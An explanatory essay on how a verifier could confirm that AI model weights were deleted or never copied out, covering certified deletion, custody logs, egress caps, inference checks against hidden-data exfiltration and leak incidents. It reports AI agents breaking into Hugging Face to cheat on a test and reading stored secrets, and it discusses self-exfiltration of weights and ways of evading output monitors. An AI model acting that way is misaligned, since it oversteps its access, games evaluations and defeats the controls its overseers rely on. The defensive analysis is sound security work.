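Poremba (2023), in *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors*, writes that proving the deletion of a copyable file is impossible "without any further assumptions". The qualification is needed because the argument does not apply when the verifier knows something that the holder does not control.

### A crushed drive and The Guardian's computers

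Suppose an engineer copies a model file to a second drive, which a courier takes abroad. A week later, the state brings the original drive to a neutral site. Inspectors check the file's hash to confirm that it is the right model, then crush the drive and melt the pieces. They have established that one copy is gone, but the hash, the video and the melted metal would be the same if the engineer had made no copy. Finer shredding and more cameras would make the inspectors surer that this drive was destroyed, but would not help them determine whether another copy exists.

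Something close to this happened in London in July 2013. *The Guardian* had computers containing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA). After the British government threatened to sue and to stop the newspaper's reporting, its editors agreed to destroy the computers under the supervision of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. The Intercept's *The Way GCHQ Obliterated The Guardian’s Laptops May Have Revealed More* (2015) describes more than three hours of work with angle grinders and drills. GCHQ's instructions covered the processors, keyboards, power controllers and trackpad controllers as well as the storage, and its officers filmed the work on their phones.

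The newspaper's editor, Alan Rusbridger, testified to a parliamentary committee that December. The transcript in the House of Commons' *Counter-terrorism* report records him saying he had told the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, that "there were copies elsewhere" and that the destruction would not stop the reporting. *Rusbridger* (Ponsford, 2013) reports that he told the hearing there were copies at *The Washington Post*, in Rio de Janeiro and in Germany, besides one shared with *The New York Times*. DW's *Muzzling the press* quotes him calling the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism".

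Destroying the Guardian's hard drives removed one set of files from a building where a foreign intelligence service might have stolen them. An NSA official seems to have seen the benefit as similarly limited. WGBH's *U.S. Had Heads Up Over Destruction Of Guardian Hard Drives* (2014) quotes his email of July 19, 2013: "Good news, at least on this front". British officials knew about the other copies because Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor, had told them, and the destroyed drives could not have shown whether he was telling the truth.

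Two technologists who later examined the remains suggested that GCHQ distrusted every chip that could store data. They said the trackpad controller can hold up to 2 megabits. At 4 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would fill about two million of these controllers, so inspectors need not worry about weights in a trackpad. But a single controller could hold thousands of 256-bit encryption keys, and a state with an encrypted copy of its model abroad would need to save only the key from destruction to keep the model.

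### Quantum states that nobody can copy

The premise that anyone can copy the file is true of ordinary digital data but not of quantum states. Cryptographers have used this difference to design *certified deletion*, which lets the recipient of an encrypted message prove they have given up any chance of reading it.

The basic unit is the qubit, a quantum system such as a single photon, which can carry a bit in either of two ways, called bases. In the computational basis, the sender prepares the state |0⟩ for a 0 and |1⟩ for a 1. In the Hadamard basis, the sender uses equal mixtures of those two states, which differ only in a sign:

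|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 for a 0, and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 for a 1

Someone who measures a qubit in the basis the sender used gets the right bit, but measuring in the other basis gives 0 or 1 at random and destroys the original bit.

The recipient cannot get around this by copying the qubit first. Quantum operations are linear, so a machine's effect on a sum of states is the sum of its effects on each. A machine that turned |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩ would therefore turn |+⟩ into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Two copies of |+⟩ would be (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a different state. No machine can therefore copy both kinds of qubit, a result called the no-cloning principle.

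Broadbent and Islam built their scheme on these two bases, and Bartusek and Khurana simplified it. The simpler version works as follows for one secret bit, with an eight-qubit example from Cheng and Guo (2025), in *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion*:

| Qubit | Basis | Bit | Purpose | Result in the Hadamard basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational | 1 | Mask | Random |
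| 2 | Computational | 0 | Mask | Random |
| 3 | Hadamard | 0 | Check | 0 |
| 4 | Hadamard | 0 | Check | 0 |
| 5 | Hadamard | 1 | Check | 1 |
| 6 | Computational | 1 | Mask | Random |
| 7 | Computational | 1 | Mask | Random |
| 8 | Hadamard | 1 | Check | 1 |

1. The sender chooses the bits and bases at random and sends the qubits.
2. The sender combines the four mask bits into one, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Here three are, so the mask is 1. The sender flips the secret bit if the mask is 1, encrypts the result together with the list of bases, and sends that too.
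3. To read the secret, the recipient needs the decryption key, which reveals the bases. It then measures qubits 1, 2, 6 and 7 in the computational basis and undoes the mask.
4. To delete the secret, the recipient measures all eight qubits in the Hadamard basis before it has the key, and sends back the results as a certificate.
5. The sender accepts the certificate if the results for qubits 3, 4, 5 and 8 are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

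The measurement that produces the certificate also randomizes the mask qubits, so the secret is lost even if the recipient gets the key later. The recipient cannot avoid measuring the mask qubits this way because it does not know which ones they are. If it measured every qubit in the computational basis to save the mask, each check result would have a 1/2 chance of being correct. The certificate would then pass with probability (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16, with four check qubits, and about 1 in 10^30 with 100.

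A recipient could also try something subtler than measuring each qubit in one basis or the other. Broadbent and Islam rule out all such strategies with an uncertainty relation for n qubits:

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

X stands for the results of measuring the sender's qubits in the computational basis, and Z for the results in the Hadamard basis. Z′ is the certificate, and E is whatever else the recipient has kept. Each H measures, in bits, how uncertain one thing is given another. If the certificate reliably matches Z, the second term is close to zero, so the first must be close to n. What the recipient has kept is then almost useless for guessing the mask.

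### From one secret bit to useful systems

Broadbent and Islam's scheme encrypts a single message with a key that the sender and recipient share. Bartusek and Khurana gave a general method for adding certified deletion to other kinds of encryption, including public-key encryption and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Once the server produces a valid certificate, no amount of computing power would recover the data.

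These schemes need a sender who can prepare and transmit qubits. Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, a paper from September, removed that requirement. The client and the server exchange only ordinary messages, and the server prepares the quantum state itself. It uses a function that gives the same output y for two different inputs, a pair that is hard to find without a secret held by the client. At the end of the exchange, the server holds a combination of both inputs, x₀ and x₁:

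(|0, x₀⟩ + (−1)^p |1, x₁⟩)/√2

The value p, which is 0 or 1, sets the sign between the two halves of the state and masks the secret bit. To delete the secret, the server measures the state and gets either x₀ or x₁. Only one half of the state remains after the measurement, so the sign between the halves is lost. The measurement result is the deletion certificate, and anyone can check it by applying the function to it and seeing whether the output is y.

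The server still needs a quantum computer, and the guarantee is weaker because it depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called learning with errors. Kalai and Raizes think an ordinary upload is unlikely to protect against unlimited computing power, because the messages determine the quantum state and the server can keep a copy of them.

### What weights would need to benefit

Training produces weights on ordinary chips, and every existing model has been in copyable form since its first checkpoint. Encoding a model's weights in qubits now would not affect any copies made earlier. Certified deletion could show that no copy remains only if the weights had existed solely in quantum form from the beginning.

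The scheme also protects a sender against a recipient. It could help a developer that lends its model to a foreign cloud company and wants proof that the company no longer has it. The state in the running example made the model itself, so it is in the sender's position, and the scheme does not affect the unencoded copy a sender starts with. A neutral body could encode the weights and hand them back, but the state would first have to delete its originals, and that deletion is what the rival wanted proved.

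The recipient also needs the key to run the model, but Broadbent and Islam require that the key stay hidden until after the certificate. In Cheng and Guo's example, a recipient who knows the bases can measure qubits 1, 2, 6 and 7 in the computational basis without disturbing them, read the secret, and still get the right results from the other four. The recipient then has both the secret and a valid certificate.

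*Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) gives a general form of this objection. Decryption that almost always succeeds barely changes the quantum state, so no scheme with reliable decryption can stop someone from reading the message and then certifying its deletion. A holder that decrypts the weights to run them on ordinary chips could therefore save them to a drive and still produce a valid certificate. Under Cheng and Guo's own remedy, an honest recipient can read the message only half the time.

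Homomorphic encryption would let a party run the model without decrypting the weights, but it would require enormous amounts of computation. The answers would also be encrypted, so that party could not use them without the key. Bartusek and Khurana's guarantee holds only if the server follows the protocol while it computes. They left protection against a server that cheats during computation to future work.

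Secure key leasing, a different line of research, is closer to what would support a pledge to delete a model. As *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) explains, certified deletion revokes access to data, while key leasing revokes the ability to compute a function. A language model is a function, but it is far larger than the cryptographic operations studied in this research. A user could also save the model's answers during the lease and train an imitation on them.

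Storage is another obstacle. At 4 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model contains 4 trillion bits, and encoding each bit separately with, say, 256 qubits would take about 10^15 qubits. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) presents schemes in which the number of qubits grows only in proportion to the length of the message, but the model would still need trillions. In 2025 a team at the California Institute of Technology trapped 6,100 atoms for use as qubits, a record at the time, and the atoms held their quantum states for about 13 seconds.

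The holder could instead keep the weights on ordinary drives, encrypted with a 256-bit key, and encode only the key in qubits, which would take 65,536 qubits at 256 per bit. The deletion would then last only as long as the cipher remained unbroken, and anyone who had ever read the key could have written it down.

### What a verifier could know from outside

The premise that all evidence comes from the holder is easier to change. Suppose the state had trained its model in a sealed building, and the verifier had watched every exit since before the first checkpoint and knew that no data had left. Every copy would then be inside, so destroying all the storage in the building would prove deletion, even though the file is still just as easy to copy.

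Knowing how much a device can store also helps. If a device has exactly 2 TB of memory and no connection to anything else, the verifier can fill it with 2 TB of random data and ask for the data back. A device that returns all of it has no room left for a hidden copy of the weights. This is the idea behind proofs of secure erasure, which Poremba describes as a limited form of deletion that depends on bounded memory. But a holder who has copied the weights to a second drive can pass the test and still keep them.

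Each method of verifying a claim about weights therefore depends on an assumption that the verifier must be able to check or be willing to accept:

| Method | Assumption | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a drive before witnesses | The witnesses saw the real drive and report truthfully | The copy on that drive is gone |
| Proof of secure erasure | The device has no extra memory and no outside help | That device no longer contains the weights |
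| Complete history of copies | Reliable records go back to the first checkpoint | The declared copies are the only ones |
| Egress limit | The limit covers every way out, including people's pockets | No full copy has left the facility |
| Keys locked inside chips | The weights and the key never existed in readable form outside the chips | Copies elsewhere are unreadable, and destroying the keys deletes them all |
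| Sworn statements | People who know of a hidden copy fear the penalty for lying | A hidden copy is less likely |

In practice the verifier will be only partly confident in any of these methods, so d will lie between zero and one. If one method would expose a hidden copy half the time and another 80% of the time, and the two fail independently, together they would expose it 90% of the time. If neither found a copy, the verifier's estimate would fall from 30% to about 4%. But a holder determined to cheat will try to defeat both methods at once, for example by falsifying the records and choosing the witnesses who vouch for them. In that case the second method adds less than the calculation suggests.

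Guarded exits and erasure tests also cannot show what happened before the inspectors arrived, such as whether an engineer took a copy home on a drive a year earlier.

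## Custody: accounting for every copy from training onward

Good records kept by the holder since training began can cover the period before inspectors arrived. Police and courts call such records a chain of custody. Everyone who handles a piece of evidence signs for it, and the signatures account for every hour since an officer picked it up.

A chain of custody has to be stricter for a file than for a physical object, because someone can copy the weights without removing them. A single unwatched hour breaks the chain even if nothing is missing afterwards. The records therefore have to cover every occasion on which a person or program could have read the file.

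### The parts of the chain

The chain starts with the first checkpoint. The holder records its hash, its location and the people responsible for it, then adds an entry whenever anyone makes, moves or destroys a copy. At any moment, the number of copies should equal the first copy plus all those made since, minus all those destroyed. The end of the record for the trillion-weight model might look like this, leaving out the earlier checkpoints:

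| Event | Change | Copies on record |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends in data center A | +1 | 1 |
| Engineers put a backup in data center B | +1 | 2 |
| Eight groups of chips load the model to serve users | +8 | 10 |
| The backup drive fails and two custodians crush it | −1 | 9 |
| Engineers make a new backup | +1 | 10 |

Real records would be much longer. A run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 of them. Large runs also keep many complete copies of the weights in chip memory at once, because separate groups of chips work on different batches of text.

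Each entry includes the copy's hash and, for a quantized or fine-tuned version, the file it came from. A rule can require the holder to state a new copy's purpose, location and planned destruction date before making it. Without such a rule, engineers tend to leave copies in places with weaker protection. RAND lists taking these less secure copies as one way to steal a model, and recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems even at the second-lowest of its five security levels.

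Unused copies can go into sealed storage. A numbered seal on a cabinet, like those nuclear inspectors use, shows whether anyone has opened it. For copies in use, the usual safeguard is to require two people for each sensitive action. If one custodian in a hundred would help a thief, and the holder pairs custodians at random, both would help in only about one pair in 10,000. This calculation doesn't apply when the holder is a dishonest state, because the state can order both custodians to cooperate. A rival would therefore want one of the two to be its own inspector.

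The records must also be hard to rewrite. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash depends on the one before:

h(n) = H( h(n−1), entry n )

Each log entry has a hash, a fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous hash. Suppose the verifier receives the latest hash every evening. If the holder later changes the third entry, its hash and every later hash change, so the log no longer matches what the verifier has on file. This detects changes only to what is in the log. If an engineer copies the weights and never records the copy, all the hashes still match.

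### Why the chain cannot start later

Suppose the state finishes training on January 1 and inspectors seal its data centers on July 1. Copying the 2-terabyte file over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. The state would therefore have to account for each of the nearly 8,700 half-hours between those dates, as well as for the months of training before them. Even perfect records from July onward would not reveal a copy moved out in March.

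A developer can prepare to account for its copies before any agreement exists by keeping a tamper-evident log from the first day of training and sending each day's hash to an outside party, such as a court or a foreign standards body. Years later, it can use those hashes to show that it did not write the log afterwards to satisfy a treaty. But it can't show that the log was complete unless an independent observer was watching the facility at the time.

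### RAND's security levels

The strength of a chain of custody also depends on how hard it would have been to steal a copy without leaving an entry. RAND's 2024 study, based largely on interviews with about 30 experts, grades this by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access logs, encryption where practical |
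| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

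The study describes 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They include stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers, electronic emissions and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Most have real precedents. Strong protection against one does not make up for weakness against another, because a thief needs only one route. If each of the 38 had a 1% chance of success and they were independent, there would be about a 32% chance that at least one succeeded.

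The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about cutting access to the weights to no more than a few dozen people, which some wanted and others considered unnecessary or impractical.

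In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", but it has since changed its view for data centers that only run trained models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that developers can build such facilities to SL5 with proven technologies, including data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step. The design does not cover training, when the first copies of the weights are made.

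### The Security Level 5 draft

The draft standard of March 2026 covers training as well. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They started with the requirements that take longest to meet, such as those for special buildings and chips.

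The standard calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains *weight enclaves*, even more isolated areas that hold every system with direct access to the most capable models. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Programs must be tested and cryptographically signed before they can run there, and engineers can't write code interactively inside. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave.

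The surrounding rooms resemble those where governments handle top-secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and double doors that control passage. Two authorized people must be present at all times. The racks holding the most capable models need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

Staff fall into five tiers according to their access. Everyone completes a background form modeled on the one for US government clearances. The company also interviews people in the top two tiers and their references, and rescreens the top tier every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies have limited ability to investigate employees, and that stopping this kind of attacker may require government help.

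Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other, so any transfer too large for the data cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. A company that moves its model from one site to another therefore puts a complete copy on portable drives, and the chain-of-custody record has to cover those drives until someone wipes them.

A rival state could not rely on the draft's certification of buildings, because the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a facility meets the physical requirements. The verifier would need to inspect the building.

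AI companies rarely describe their current security on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its own ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. The closest level on RAND's scale is SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models that reach certain capabilities, not to rate the company's present defenses.

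### What a year without alarms is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that someone stole a company's weights during the past year, and a 50% chance that the company would have noticed a theft. Of 100 such companies, 20 would have their weights stolen, and 10 of those would notice. The other 90 would report no theft, and 10 of them would be wrong. If a company reports no theft, the chance that its weights were stolen is therefore 10 in 90, or about 11%.

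The result depends heavily on the chance of noticing a theft:

| Chance of noticing a theft | Chance that the weights are gone after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 1% | 19.8% |
| 31% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

Brown and colleagues modeled theft over a network by assuming a 0.1% chance of detection per day. A theft that took a whole year would then be detected 31% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^365 is about 0.31. One that took ten days would be detected only 1% of the time, so a year without a detection would give the verifier almost no evidence that the weights hadn't been stolen. They note that the daily chance varies greatly with the situation.

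Several years without a detected theft do not make it more likely that the weights are safe, because each year also brings a new chance of theft. With the original figures, the probability that no theft has occurred is multiplied by 0.8/0.9 each year. After five years without a detection, it is about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance that someone has a copy. This assumes that the company notices a theft in the same year or never. If it could also discover thefts later, the probability that none had occurred would be somewhat higher. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone finds them.

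The calculation also assumes an honest company, because a holder that made the extra copy itself would not report it.

### How known losses came to light

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it suspected it came from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized version of an older model.

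In both cases the public found out because the person who had the weights released them. A foreign intelligence service that had them would keep quiet. Meta and Mistral had also shared the models with outsiders, so even perfect internal custody would not have prevented the leaks.

A break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, took longer to understand. Fireworks noticed unauthorized use of its internal credentials on October 6, 2026. Its first notice, reporting no sign that model data had leaked, came on October 9, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) likewise reports that the company at first detected no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets.

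On November 9 Fireworks announced that the same breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete models" could mean unfinished checkpoints or parts of finished models. An auditor relying on the first notice would have recorded a clean result for a month.

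The weights may not have been the target. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, traces the attack to a financially motivated group, and Fireworks linked it to a wave of crimes in which hackers steal access to AI models and resell it. Greig also reports that in a second breach, on October 24, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. A chain of custody limited to the company's own equipment would not have covered that route.

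Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks told Notion, a customer, on November 2 about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Two days later, Notion deleted everything it had on Fireworks' systems. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have customer data as well. Notion's deletion could not remove any copies the attackers had made in October.

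The intruder can also be an AI model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many companies' weights, while looking for material to help them cheat on a test. According to OpenAI, both companies' security teams noticed the activity independently. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets. A company's records of who could reach its weights therefore have to include its AI agents as well as its staff.

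Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" in its first disclosure, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), while it was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customer data. Investigators often have to word a clean finding as an absence of evidence, because they can only report on the traces they found.

### Duties to report a theft

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the requirement would not cover a spy quietly copying them. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Before signing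 the act that December, the governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about them. The deadlines in the American laws also start only when the company finds out.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer who suspects that another model was copied from its own can compare the two models' *fingerprints*, which are features a model already has, such as the pattern of its weights or an unusual mistake. In 2024, users noticed that Llama 3-V, a model from a small team that included Stanford students, closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese open model. The Chinese model's developers found that both models could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, an ability that came from training data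 the developers had never published, and that both made the same errors. The students apologized and withdrew their model.

A *watermark* is a signal that the owner adds on purpose. One method hides each bit of a message in a large number of weights. The owner picks R weights and a secret pattern of signs s, each +1 or −1. To store a bit b, also +1 or −1, the owner changes each weight slightly:

w(new) = w(old) + γ · b · s

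To read the bit, the owner multiplies each weight by the sign assigned to it and adds the results. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving a random remainder of about σ√R, where σ is their typical size. The watermark does not cancel, and contributes γR in the direction of b. Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, which in this simple version makes the watermark's contribution six times as large as the remainder. With 10,000 weights, each one would change by only 6% of σ.

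Researchers tested a watermark that stores a 128-bit message in one layer of a small Alibaba model. That is enough to record when a copy was made and on which server, and an error-correcting code protects the message. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second. After they trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole message. But 1.2 million tokens is very little training, and they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark.

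The state with ten declared copies could give each a different watermark. Each copy would then have its own hash, which the log would have to list. If a stolen copy appeared, investigators could tell which of the ten it came from and focus on the people who had access to that one. Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as watermarked too.

Watermarks are much less useful against a dishonest holder, who can hide a copy made before adding the watermark, or subtract the watermark exactly because they know the secret pattern. Both techniques also need a model to examine. A match is strong evidence that the model is a copy, but failing to find one doesn't rule out stolen weights stored on a hidden drive.

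## Non-transfer: limiting and logging what leaves a data center

A stolen copy of the weights may never be found, so a verifier needs evidence that does not depend on finding one. Network connections are a good place to collect that evidence, because a weights file is large and a meter can measure how much data goes out. If less data has left through the network since the first checkpoint than the smallest usable copy contains, no complete copy has left that way.

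Suppose the smallest usable copy of the trillion-weight model is 144 GB, its size at 1.15 bits per weight. The data center has an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time, of 100 megabytes a day. Sending a complete copy would take 1,440 days, so for almost four years the limit alone rules out a complete transfer over the network. After that, the data that has left could add up to a complete copy, so the verifier needs another reason to think it doesn't.

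### The minimum time to move a model

Most data centers that serve customers send out far more than 100 megabytes a day, but only part of that traffic could secretly carry weights. The minimum time in days is:

T = (M / c) / (D × s)

M is the model's original size and c is the compression factor, which is 16 if the file shrinks to a sixteenth of its size. D is the amount of data that leaves each day, and s is the share of it that could carry hidden data.

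Brown and colleagues use nearly the same formula for a thief who receives the weights through fake customer accounts. They replace D with the data sent to each user multiplied by the number of accounts the thief controls. For a dishonest holder, D is all the outgoing traffic, because the holder can decide who receives it. Brown and colleagues also put M × c in the numerator, although they define c as the reduction in size. With c = 16, a compressed model would therefore take 16 times longer to steal, when it should be 16 times faster. Their formula gives the right answer for this compression only if c is 1/16.

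How low a company can set the limit depends on what it sells, because a limit that suits a text service would shut down a voice service. In Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario, an average user receives ten 500-word pages a day, or 30 kilobytes at six bytes per word. A million users therefore need 30 GB a day. Another of their scenarios adds half an hour of speech, which takes up about 7.2 megabytes at 32 kilobits per second, 240 times as much as the text.

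### How developers build the caps

An intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit that runs as software on it. The draft SL5 standard's control on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), therefore calls for hardware that limits the rate of data leaving each weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues describe this limit as the "hard cap" that still applies if an attack goes undetected. They don't give a number, because each organization sets its own limit based on the size of its model and how long it wants a theft to take.

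The approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The draft requires other controls where it is not. A company that uses its best model mainly for its own research can meet the size condition more easily than one serving the public. It can also use less bandwidth by keeping data-heavy systems inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning text from its answers, or sending out only summarized results.

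RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers relies on data diodes. A typical diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. An incoming diode can deliver questions without letting data out, but the answers still have to leave. An outgoing diode stops an intruder from sending commands in through that link but does not limit how much data leaves. RAND combines its diodes with strict separation between parts of the system and with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. It recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

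Anthropic limits egress in a less isolated setting. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's egress controls as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other security measures. These controls can block unusual outgoing traffic that suggests theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until moving the weights out undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems. It also said that setting up the controls had required it to learn how data was flowing out, and that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

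The controls were still in use in February 2026, when Anthropic published a risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The report lists them among the obstacles to the model copying out its own weights, partly because employees watch for computing jobs that use an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth. Neither document gives the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

### Checking a model's answers against a trusted rerun

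Another way to lengthen the minimum time is to reduce s, the share of traffic that could carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by rerunning some of the model's answers on a separate computer. The paper considers an intruder who controls the server running the model and can change its answers before they leave.

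The method relies on the server picking each token of its output with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same token. In one common procedure, the server adds a seeded random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

The two computers sometimes produce different outputs even when nobody has tampered with either one. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference like this can change which one is chosen.

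The proposed system works as follows:

1. A gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and its code.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random and processes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick that token with that seed, allowing for rounding. It flags tokens that fall below a threshold.
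4. Security staff investigate unusual numbers of flags. They can slow down the users or isolate the machines involved.

The verification server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, which typically lets it handle three to ten times as much text with the same hardware. It also needs to check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of all messages carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling works only if the intruder cannot predict which messages the server will check.

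An intruder who wants to avoid flags can send only tokens that the check would accept. If A(t) is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, the most data an answer can hide, in bits, is:

hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ |A(t)|

An intruder can hide no data at a position where the check accepts only one token, and one bit where it accepts two. Without the check, the intruder could choose any token in the model's vocabulary and hide about 16 bits per token. The check's limit applies to every method of hiding data in the choice of tokens, so the defender does not have to guess which method an intruder will use.

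Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding allowed more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, an answer could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.13% of what it could hide without checks. They acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that raise the share of such positions.

### What the experiments measured

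Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, their likelihood estimate gave about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens the worst possible score, so they added a second test based on how high the model had ranked the token before any randomness. The combined check left less than 0.5% of that model's traffic capacity usable for hidden data. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

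The paper estimates that, at that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The one-day figure works only if traffic is 1,000 gigabytes (1 TB) a day, which one of the paper's charts also assumes. The check then leaves at most 5 GB a day for hidden data, which gives the 200 days. The paper writes the traffic as "1000Gb" per day, which would normally mean gigabits, but 1,000 gigabits is only 125 GB, and moving 1 TB would then take eight days even without the check.

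The paper also states its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and as 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The charts show the rate in percent, so the lower figure is probably the intended one. An honest answer of 500 tokens would set off five false alarms on average at 1%, but only about one such answer in twenty would set off any at 0.01%.

Results may be worse on a commercial service than in these tests, because its machines handle many users at once and round numbers less consistently. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own hardware. They did not test a common technique for speeding up models, in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to accept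 or reject. Some versions of this technique would make more tokens acceptable, which would let more hidden data through.

### What compression does to the 200 days

A thief who sends the whole 1 TB file at 5 GB a day needs 200 days. If the thief first compresses the file 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, only 62.5 GB has to leave, which takes 12.5 days.

The table applies the same traffic, 1 TB a day, to the trillion-weight model.

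| Copy of the trillion-weight model | Size | Minimum time without the check | Minimum time with 0.5% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 2 days | 400 days |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 12 hours | 100 days |
| 1.15 bits, repaired afterwards | 144 GB | 3.5 hours | 29 days |
| 0.1 bits, not shown to work | 12.5 GB | 18 minutes | 2.5 days |

A shorter theft also gives the defender less time to notice it. At the 0.1% daily chance of detection used earlier, the chance of catching the thief falls from 18% over 200 days to about 1% over 12.5 days.

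The holder could make up for compression by lowering the egress limit. To keep the 144 GB copy from leaving within five years, it would have to limit hidden data to less than about 79 MB a day. If the check leaves 0.5% of traffic usable for hidden data, total traffic could be at most about 16 GB a day, enough for roughly half a million of the text-only users described earlier. A service with hundreds of millions of users could not operate under that limit.

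### Exits that the network cap does not cover

Both papers leave out physical theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief cannot load the weights onto a USB drive, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude attackers who can steal hardware. One 2 TB memory card holds as much data as 400 days of hidden traffic at 5 GB a day. The SL5 draft requires large transfers between enclaves to be made on physical drives, so people would have a legitimate reason to carry drives out.

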